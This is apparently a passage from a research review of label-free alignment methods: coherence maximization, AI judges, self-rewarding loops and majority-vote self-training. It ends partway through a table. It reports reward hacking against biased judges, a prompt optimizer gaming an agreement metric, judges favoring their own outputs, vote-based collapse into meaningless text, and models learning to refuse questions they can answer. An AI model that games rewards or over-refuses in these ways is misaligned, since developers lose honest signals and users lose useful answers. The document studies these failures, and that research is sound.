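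This is also their reply to the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. A false theory may be consistent with itself, but it will usually conflict with something else the model has learned, which lowers its joint probability. The model can be wrong about some questions, as long as the true set of answers is more coherent than the average set drawn from the model. If it isn't, they acknowledge, the method may settle on coherent but false answers.

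Their experiments offer some support for this in mathematics. They gave a small model honest solutions by GPT-5 and others that GPT-5 had written to be wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest ones scored higher on how much solutions to related problems helped predict one another. A false step in a proof can conflict with many true statements, so related solutions can expose it.

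The mathematical guarantee is more limited. Qiu and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on accuracy for methods that combine coherence with some labeled examples, and show that the bound is best when the pretrained model closely matches the process that generates correct answers. The claim that coherence alone gives an equivalent result is only a conjecture. They also say they haven't compared their approach with other ways of preventing overfitting.

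The reply is much weaker for values, because human text contains several positions that are each coherent. A liberal and a conservative view of taxation can both be consistent with all known facts, and the base model was trained on many defenses of each. One of them will still have a higher joint probability, but possibly for a bad reason.

Suppose 1% of writers all give the same answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions, while the other 99% answer each question independently and split evenly on each one. The minority's set of answers has a probability of about 1.1%. Every other set has a probability of about 0.1%, because the majority's answers are spread over 1,024 combinations. The most coherent set is therefore the one that only 1% of writers consistently hold.

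That is an extreme case. If 70% of the majority agreed on each question, their most common set of answers would have a probability of 2.8% and would win. But with twenty questions, that probability would fall to 0.08%, and the minority would win again. Maximizing coherence favors views that people tend to hold together, and the advantage grows with the number of questions. Real opinions are correlated in more complicated ways, but the calculation doesn't ensure that the winning set of answers is the one most people would choose.

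One of Qiu and colleagues' own experiments shows something similar with style. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer 16 questions, 12 scientific and 4 emotional, each time using its answers to the others as context. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming." The answers became more coherent by adopting a style that suited only the four emotional questions. The researchers say they chose the setup that showed this effect most clearly, and that two other setups were less consistent.

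Qiu and colleagues cite the moral defense of slavery as a false position that people eventually exposed as incoherent, because it conflicted with universal human rights. But a conflict between two beliefs doesn't show which one to give up, and a defender of slavery could stay consistent by rejecting universal rights. Qiu and colleagues also rely on new observations arriving over time, while ICM labels a fixed dataset with a fixed model. They leave open whether the available evidence determines a unique answer.

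*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, tested ICM directly on moral judgments, using four base models. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model on a sample of everyday moral judgments from the Norm Bank dataset. On the ETHICS benchmark, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, which includes items such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbor's dog expired meat. The same model's accuracy only rose from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant.

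These results support the claim that base models have learned a good deal about ordinary morality. They provide little evidence about disputed questions, because ETHICS excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which annotators largely agreed. The annotators also all came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In a third test, about whether different groups of people have basic rights, ICM reduced the error rate from 12.0% to 4.1%. However, an error on this test is a failure to affirm a right, so labeling every statement true would produce a perfect score.

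Where people disagree, someone still has to decide which position the labels should reflect. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which of two answers better follows a written constitution, with people checking that the model interprets it as intended. This would replace the annotators, but people would still write the constitution.

### Human inputs in Internal Coherence Maximization

| Entry point | What people supplied | Evidence of its effect |
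|---|---|---|
| Base model | Human-written text, from which the model learned concepts such as "helpful" | Labels were no better than chance for a preference the model didn't connect with the task |
| Choice of dataset | The comparisons to label | In tests of related methods, a professor's stated answer lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods |
| Task sentence | A description such as "more helpful, harmless, and honest" | Related methods often labeled political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness |
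| Consistency rule | A ban on contradictory labels; for TruthfulQA, a rule built from the correct labels | On Alpaca, every claim almost always received the same label without it |
| Search settings and stopping time | The weight α, the number of starting labels and the end of the search | In Shrivastava and colleagues' attempt on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% |
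| Final evaluation | Votes from four annotators on Alpaca; a production reward model for the Claude assistant | No separate test |

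## What a trained model takes over from an AI judge

ICM takes its labels from a base model's own predictions. Most annotation-free pipelines instead use an AI judge, which may be accurate on some subjects and unreliable on others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested what models learn from such judges in 814 reinforcement-learning runs. The models gained very little from a judge's knowledge of individual answers, but they picked up its mistakes about whole categories of question and often exaggerated them.

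### Training a model to answer or abstain

Yue and Vance trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 750 short factual questions at a time and tested them on about 750 others. The questions came from three public datasets. A model scored 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for saying "I don't know", so answering raised its expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

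The graders included an answer key, five open judges of roughly the models' size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that could see the correct answer. The small judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At a 50% threshold, the judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and models trained on its verdicts hardly ever abstained.

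Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. They raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers, which they call the 50% and 35% cuts. At a third setting, the key-matched cut, a judge accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key.

A strict cut forces any judge to reject correct answers. If a share c of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share a, it must reject at least

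1 − a/c

of the correct ones. On PopQA, one of the three datasets, 83% of Llama's answers were correct, so a judge that accepts 35% must reject at least 58% of the correct answers, however much it knows. Its biases can then decide which ones. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, and still rejected it because the threshold was above 98%.

### Little knowledge of single answers carries over

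When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question only. A judge accepted its own model's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

Correct verdicts carried over almost as poorly. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with a rule that requires no training. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed, as often as the trained model abstained. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Training with Sonnet gave a score 0.3 points above the rule's, and training with the judge that saw the correct answers gave a score 1.0 points above it, but both leads were within the margin of error.

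Yue and Vance also compared the model's answers to each question before and after training. The knowledge of these three graders added 0.4 to 1.2 points over training on the model's own majority vote, or about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. They explain that a reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives, and that the trained model must answer new questions without the grader. Learning who directed one film also gives the model little help in working out who directed another.

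### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

A trained model can apply a judge's verdicts on a category to new questions because it can recognize the category in them. Yue and Vance listed 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and 65 present-day ones, and left all of them out of training. Before training, Llama named the right capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and about 1% of the present-day states.

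The training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states. Llama had answered all twelve correctly, but the judge had rejected eleven of its answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

To test whether those few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched cut into a fixed list and changed only the twelve verdicts. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the list accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the list rejected them all. In a stricter version based on another judge, rejecting just four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

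Which answers a grader rejects matters more than how many. Some graders rejected whole categories of question but no capitals, and the models trained on their judgments abstained on about two-thirds of new questions while still answering nearly all those about capitals of former states. When a grader rejected as many answers at random, Llama refused to answer most questions about present-day capitals. A model seems to single out a category when the grader rejects answers in it and accepts similar answers outside it.

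The trained models also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with that judge refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% of the time on present-day ones.

The table gives Llama's average results on PopQA and the list of capitals. The score uses the training reward, recalculated with the true answers.

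| Grader | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, 50% threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched cut | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 69.0 | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, 35% cut | 67.6 | 95% |
| Model's own majority vote | 82.9 | 11% |

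The judge's strictness accounts for part of the 98%. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until models trained on it abstained about as often, Llama refused roughly half the former-state capitals. The key-matched cut is better evidence of the judge's influence, because equally strict random rejections there led to refusals on only 4% to 5% of the capitals. But individual runs with the Qwen judge at that cut ranged from 10% to 68%, and two of the four judges tested there led to refusals on only 3% and 7%.

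The judges mainly changed which questions the models refused, so a developer who monitored accuracy and abstention would probably miss the problem. At the 35% cut, for every hundred new questions, models trained by judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to. Models trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same rate of abstention.

Adding more judges didn't help at this level of strictness. The majority vote of five was better than the individual judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The judges largely shared the same weakness, even though they came from different developers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that, in training with written criteria, combining judges reduces their individual biases but leaves those they share. It adds that discarding answers on which judges disagree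 could remove cases where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem.

Answer keys made by people can cause similar damage. On one dataset, the key's short reference answers failed to match 37% to 39% of correct answers. These false rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions. Its score ended up slightly lower than before training.

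### Grading by the model's own vote

Since so little of a grader's knowledge carried over to the trained model, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know." Like ICM, this method uses the model's agreement with itself as the label.

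Across six combinations of model and dataset, the vote scored on average only 0.2 points below the answer key. With the vote, Qwen refused only 9% of the former-state capitals and Llama 11%. Better graders still scored higher than the vote, Sonnet by 2.0 points on average and the judge that saw the correct answers by 3.1.

The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. In one of the six combinations, answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded too many errors and scored 3.4 points below the key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this. But finding the right threshold requires some correct labels, and even 100 of them left a range of 15 to 31 samples in this case. People therefore still influence the result through the labels used to set the threshold, the choice of questions, and the value of "I don't know".

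### From factual questions to values

Yue and Vance studied short factual answers, and their training penalized large changes to the model. They also looked for a similar effect in refusals of ordinary requests. Two untrained models answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in particular categories, so there was no blind spot to pass on, and Yue and Vance didn't train a model. We don't yet know whether the effect occurs in open-ended conversation.

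A judge's value judgments may carry over to new questions, as some of its grading errors did. The researchers divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. The ratio was about zero for accepting wrong answers at random, 0.67 for rewarding long answers, and 0.77 to 0.87 for rejecting answers to recognizable types of question. Many value judgments also concern recognizable topics or styles. If a judge slightly favored cautious answers about medication, the trained model might become cautious about nearly every question on the subject. This is a guess based on the results for capitals, and values may behave differently.

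Such a fault would be harder to find than a missing capital city. Researchers can block a refusal to answer a question about Yugoslavia and check the answer in an atlas, but they have no comparable reference for how deferential an assistant should be. The own-vote method has the same difficulty, because a disputed moral question may have no correct answer to use when setting the cutoff.

Two other experiments show preferences passing between models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used teacher models to label ordinary task data, then fine-tuned three small models on it. The small models adopted the teachers' value preferences in every combination tested. However, they learned by imitating the teachers' answers, whereas a judge supplies only scores.

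*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the case of an AI judge, because it used judges with different personas to score number sequences. The trained models picked up some of the judges' traits. In one test involving sloths and lemurs, the model moved in the judge's direction in all eight pairs of runs with one version of the reward, and in six of eight with another. A person reading the number sequences would be unlikely to notice the judge's influence. The personas were artificial, but real judges have leanings too, and Christian and colleagues traced some of the leanings in reward models to pretraining.

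### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge's verdict can also depend on who wrote the answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those by other models or people. All three favored their own. When asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time.

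Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same trend. The researchers say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

A judge might also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell the answer is bad. A model that gets a question wrong will often struggle to grade other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65.4% probability of being the better choice. It gave other models' wrong answers about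 42%, so only the 23-point difference suggests self-preference.

In reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias. In the news summary test, GPT-4 favored other models' inferior summaries more than its own. But the control may remove too much. If a judge also favors models similar to itself, using one of their answers for comparison would hide part of the bias.

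More recent evidence suggests that a real preference remains. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written the answer themselves. On a benchmark of health conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

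*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers, which holds answer quality constant. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than other judges did. The effect was almost the same without written criteria, at 1.26 positions. It was 1.27 positions for answers from the judge's model family, but that average includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favor other models in the family.

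When a judge compares answers from several models, self-preference can pull the trained model toward the judge's habits. In a self-rewarding loop, one model writes all the answers, so it can't favor one over another just for being its own. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If predictability is the cause, a model that grades itself may reward its most typical answers, which could reduce variety over many rounds.

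A related effect appears even without training. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated what happens when AI systems search the web and find articles based on their own earlier answers. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the systems ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one set of simulations, they cited 38.9% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 9.4% of other AI-generated sources and 7.4% of human-written ones. Among sources that an AI judge had given top marks for relevance, organization and directness, the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3%. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the systems favored the content of these articles or their style.

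### Training against a judge with a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, praise for the model's own answer, and a particular format. The "clean" score came from an ordinary AI judge, so it was free only of the added bias. The researchers trained a 4B model separately on instruction-following tasks and health questions, which gave eight combinations of feature and task.

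In six of the eight cases, the training reward kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. The exceptions were blessing phrases in instruction following and the special format in health. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely in those tasks to have much chance of learning that they earned a bonus, and that longer training might have led to reward hacking there too.

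Reward hacking began sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this tendency early in training by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For self-praise, this ratio was 0.53 in instruction following and 0.57 in health, and reward hacking began after 478 and 460 training steps. For blessing phrases in health, the ratio was 1.02 and reward hacking began after 68 steps. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that biases that overlap with real quality may lead to reward hacking soonest.

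The damage also appeared on separate tests. On a health benchmark, training with the clean score raised the model's result from 42.8 to 47.4, while adding the reward for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But the self-praising model could score higher on a general benchmark graded by an AI judge. After training on instruction following, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge also favored some of the learned habits.

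### Checking a judge against human labels

Developers can look for such biases by comparing a judge's scores with people's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how this can mislead. An AI judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and developers adjusted its prompt using 15 code directories. The judge eventually matched the reference score for 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9%.

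Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting: the prompt suited the 15 examples better than code in general. But senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores had labeled the other 39. If the engineers' 15 were also the ones used for tuning, as seems likely, some of the drop may reflect differences between the engineers and that model. The sample is also so small that matching 12 of 15 scores is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Developers who choose a judge prompt by its agreement with human rankings, as Yuan and colleagues did, face the same risk when they have few examples.

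Rewriting the criteria did little to help. The judge matched 46.3% of the 54 scores with the first prompt and between 42.6% and 46.3% with four revisions. Asking it to give its reasons before its score raised the match to 51.9%, only three more directories than with the first prompt.

The measure of agreement can itself be reward-hacked. In an early version of the system, an automated optimizer replaced all the judge's criteria with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, and the software recorded a 3 for every item. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt.

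Developers who check only a judge's overall agreement with human labels can miss a blind spot, even when the labels are numerous and accurate. The Qwen judge's eleven rejections of correct former-state capitals would lower its agreement on 750 training questions by only 1.5 percentage points. A random sample of 50 of those questions has about a 43% chance of including none of the twelve capitals.

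Yue and Vance recommend a more specific check. Before training, developers can have the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then count the rejections for each kind of question. Their judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 46% of all of Llama's consistent answers and 39% of Qwen's. The check needs no correct labels, but someone has to choose the kinds of question. Yue and Vance wrote their list of capitals only after noticing the pattern in the training data.

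## What happens to self-rewarding models over more rounds

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of self-grading on a 70B model, too few to tell whether more rounds would keep improving it. Later experiments ran up to five rounds, mostly on models about a tenth of that size, and some included checks against correct answers or human rankings. In several, the score that training optimized kept rising after those independent measures had stopped improving or declined.

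### Two graders inside one model

A developer can use a model trained with DPO to rank a pair of answers in two ways. They can prompt the model to judge the answers, or they can compare log(p/p₀) for each answer, where p and p₀ are its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. DPO raises this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. If the model had a consistent standard of quality, the two rankings would mostly agree.

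Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked this over three rounds with Mistral-7B in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. On newly generated pairs, the two rankings disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round and 52.5% in the third, close to the 50% expected by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on. For those pairs, log(p/p₀) largely reproduces the old labels, so the new judge disagreed with about half of the previous judge's labels.

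The judge was probably never good, so that may not be a sign that it had improved and was correcting old mistakes. It scored only about 50% on RewardBench, where the right verdicts are known, while the version of the model that Mistral had already trained to follow instructions scored about 60%.

The instruction-trained version also shows that raw win rates can overstate a loop's progress. Its raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0%. Answers grew from about 1,550 characters to 2,870, so most of the apparent progress after the first round came from longer answers.

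To fix this, Zhou and colleagues trained the two graders to agree and had the model learn only from pairs they agreed on. Starting from the Mistral-7B base model, this raised the corrected win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% in three rounds, while the ordinary loop produced no net change. Agreement is a useful filter because the two graders were right more often when they agreed than either was alone. In the ordinary loop on the instruction-trained model, however, even the judgments they agreed on became less accurate with each round.

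### CREAM: agreement between successive rounds

CREAM compares rankings from two successive versions of the model. Wang and colleagues grade answers by log(p/p₀) throughout, without a judge prompt. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model's log(p/p₀) ranks them, with the original model as p₀.
3. The previous round's model ranks the same five answers in the same way.
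4. Five answers form ten pairs. The consistency rate C is the share of those pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, averaged over all prompts.
5. The current model's top and bottom answers form a preference pair, and the model trains on it in both directions:

loss = C × DPO(top preferred) + (1 − C) × DPO(bottom preferred)

If x is the gap inside the DPO loss, the formula becomes −C log σ(x) − (1 − C) log(1 − σ(x)), which is smallest when σ(x) = C. If the two rankings agree on 80% of pairs (C = 0.8), the loss is smallest at an 80% preference for the top answer, a gap of 1.39, and widening the gap further raises it. Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Constitutional AI's limits of 40% to 60% had a similar purpose, but its developers set them by hand.

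The tests were four sets of multiple-choice questions on science and social situations and one set of school mathematics problems, all with known correct answers. With Llama 3, the ordinary loop raised average accuracy from 80.2% to 81.0% in the first round. Accuracy then fell in each of the next four rounds, to 80.7%, 79.3%, 75.6% and 68.6%. In mathematics alone, it dropped from 78.4% to 59.3%. CREAM peaked at 83.7% in the third round and was still at 82.7% after the fifth. This is the clearest evidence that unchecked self-grading can do lasting damage and that a fairly mild correction can prevent most of it.

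It is less clear that CREAM works for the reason its paper gives. The paper describes it as learning less from unreliable pairs, but the algorithm uses one average C for the whole round, so an obvious choice and a near tie count equally. In the first round, C was apparently only 0.39, which by the formula should push the model slightly towards the answers it had ranked last. There is no earlier preference-trained model at that point, so the algorithm compares a ranking by log(p/p₀) with a ranking by log p₀. The first quantity is log p minus log p₀, so the two rankings will tend to disagree whatever the quality of the labels.

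Some of CREAM's benefit comes from training less forcefully. After two rounds, the ordinary loop reached 80.7%. A version with a quarter of the DPO weight reached 81.3%, as did a version of CREAM with a hand-picked constant for C. Full CREAM reached 83.4%, so measuring C seems to add about two points.

Agreement between versions also cannot correct a mistake that both make. The weaker Llama 2 fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds of ordinary self-grading. It scored 50.5% with CREAM, but reached 59.4% with a separate reward model that also used the correct answers. With Llama 3, however, CREAM beat the separate reward model by about a point.

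### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgments

Self-rewarding loops usually train a model only to write better answers, so any improvement in its grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains the grading as well. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the original self-rewarding experiment. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times, using the original experiment's five criteria.

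The average grades and a rule to limit length decide which answers form a pair. Suppose the best average is 4.8, the worst is 3.8, and the length parameter ρ is 0.4. Every answer within 0.4 of the best counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. Every answer within 0.4 of the worst counts as equally bad, and the longest of them becomes the rejected answer.

To build preference pairs from the judgments, the researchers take the answer to each prompt whose grades varied most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compares two judgments of that answer at a time and picks the one that applies the criteria more accurately. It compares each pair in both orders, and a win counts less in the position that wins more often. If the judgment shown first wins 70% of all comparisons, a win from first place counts 0.3 and a win from second place 0.7. A Bradley–Terry-style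 formula converts the results into a score for each judgment, and the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments form a preference pair. DPO then trains the model on both the answer pairs and the judgment pairs.

The length-corrected win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4% over the four rounds. The same loop without the contest between judgments reached 35.5%. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

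Agreement with human rankings, by contrast, did not improve overall. Before the loop, the model's grades matched volunteers' rankings on 63.2% of pairs. This fell to 57.7% in the first round, rose to 66.6% in the second and ended at 63.0%. The researchers suggest that the volunteers' answers had become too unlike the model's own to be a fair test. That is plausible, and agreement with GPT-4 on the model's own answers did rise somewhat. But no people ranked those answers, so there is no human evidence that the model got better at grading them.

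The meta-judge deteriorated after one round of training. When two judgments gave different scores, it picked the higher score 63% of the time before that round and 98% after. When the scores were equal, it favored the judgment shown first 48% of the time before and 88% after. Partly because of these biases, the researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

Grades also inflated. The researchers had successive judges grade answers from the original Llama model, so answer quality stayed constant. The mean grade still rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which a developer who followed only the model's own grades would have mistaken for progress.

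People also adjusted the loop while it ran. They changed ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.32 and later 0.4, and chose a different stopping point for almost every round. The win rate rose steadily under this supervision, but an unattended loop might have done worse.

### When good and bad answers grow alike

Preference training learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and successful training tends to remove that difference. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four rounds of an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in quality between the two answers, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two answers also grew more similar.

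This weakens learning in a direct way. For each pair, DPO changes the model's weights in proportion to

(1 − σ(x)) × [∇ log p(preferred) − ∇ log p(rejected)]

where ∇ marks the direction in which the weights would have to move to make an answer more probable. If the model represents two answers almost identically, the two directions nearly cancel out. The researchers prove that the difference shrinks to zero along with the distance between the representations.

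A smaller gap in quality between the two answers should also make the labels less reliable. Suppose the judge's error in comparing two answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The judge then picks the better answer 96% of the time when the true gap is 1.8 points, but only 58% of the time when it is 0.2. Over more rounds, the labels could therefore go from fairly reliable to close to random, even if the judge never got worse.

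The remedy uses answers from past and future versions of the model. The current model grades seven of its own answers to each prompt and seven from the starting model. Its own best answer becomes the preferred one, and the worst of all 14 becomes the rejected one. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If the current model grades an answer from this temporary model higher than the preferred one, the new answer replaces it. A second DPO run, again starting from the current model, completes the round.

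Two such rounds took about as much computation as four ordinary ones. The length-corrected win rate reached 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary loop and 8.7% at the start. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, which alone gave 25.7% after four rounds. GPT-4o judged all the comparisons behind these win rates. Always using the starting model as the bad example could also exaggerate any difference between later and earlier answers, including length. Answers grew from 1,324 characters to 2,063 with the new method and to 1,882 without it.

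### A judge trained without human preferences

In the loops described so far, the model judges which answer is better. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a judge on pairs labeled, as in RLCD, by how each answer was made. A language model answers a real user's request, then writes a slightly different request and a good answer to that one. If the user asked for a train route from Paris to Rome, for example, the altered request might ask for flights. The answer about flights is well written but wrong for this user, so it is labeled the worse one.

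The judge, which is Mixtral in the first round, evaluates each pair up to 15 times and writes out its reasoning. The researchers keep one judgment that reaches the intended verdict and discard the pair if none does. They then fine-tune Llama 3 70B Instruct on the judgments they kept, and the resulting model replaces Mixtral as the judge in later rounds.

The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% in the first round and to 88.3% by the fifth. A judge trained the same way on about 10,000 human annotations from the HelpSteer2 dataset scored 85.6%, but it did better on reasoning questions, at 86.7% compared with 81.0%. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on the same human data, using the same Llama model, scored 88.8%, so the human-labeled judge's lower overall score doesn't show that human labels are worse in general.

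The judge's agreement with human votes on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, staying between 77.5% and 79.0% in every round. There may have been little room for improvement, since GPT-4 reached only 79.1%. Still, the judge gained 13 points on RewardBench and only one on MT-Bench, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the kinds of comparison in RewardBench.

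Unlike the self-rewarding loops, this one showed no clear decline in five rounds. Two features of its design probably help. Every round restarts from the original model, so errors don't accumulate in the weights. Also, a judge that becomes biased can lose training examples but can't change the labels to match its bias.

### Majority votes and agreement on wrong answers

When a question has a short final answer, a model can grade itself by vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer. They repeated the vote at every training step, so the labels changed as the model did. Yue and Vance fixed their labels by a similar vote before training began.

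On two of three training sets, a 7B mathematics model rewarded by a vote among its own answers did about as well as when it was trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while training on correct answers continued to help. The vote-based reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers in the vote agree. The researchers note that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to stop training in time, so here again human knowledge enters through the decision of when to stop.

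Later work found the same pattern. In one example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model reasons correctly but then gives "0" as its final answer because most votes go to that answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several models for longer, and only a mathematics model trained on mathematics remained stable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the model's likeliest answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right.

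*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why voting can work even if it only reinforces the most likely answer. Each training step adds up the changes from every problem in the batch. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of how the model's output on that problem changes. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they all push in the same direction.

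Let ε be the share of problems with a wrong majority answer and B the number of problems in the batch. The sideways push from wrong labels, relative to the size of the correct update, is R, where

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

s_e is the typical size of one problem's error, and s_g is the typical size of one problem's correct update. ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely errors and correct updates, respectively, align across problems. A larger batch reduces R much less when errors share a direction. For example, if 30% of the majority answers are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, then R falls from 0.22 with 256 problems to 0.08 with 2,560 when the errors are unrelated. When they share a direction, with ρ_e at 0.045, R falls only from 0.47 to 0.45.

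In the models Wilson and colleagues measured, errors from majority voting were about as scattered as those from a random reward. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels left the direction of training unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on length ruined it.

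This also suggests why the gains end. Once a model begins to answer "0" to many different problems, it repeats the same error across them. Wilson and colleagues found that voting closely matched the correct update at every checkpoint they examined, but training on correct answers still ended ahead. The outlook is worse for preferences because an AI judge's errors often share a pattern, such as favoring longer answers. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model, which favors certain kinds of answer on every prompt, matched the correct update measurably less well than voting did.

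### The loops compared

The table lists each loop's results measured against human judgments or correct answers, leaving out win rates from AI judges. "Ordinary" means self-rewarding without the researchers' remedy.

| Loop | Starting model | Rounds | Human seed data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in the CREAM experiments | Llama 3, about 7B | 5 | About 3,400 OpenAssistant examples | Accuracy on five tests | Rose from 80.2% to 81.0%, then fell to 68.6% |
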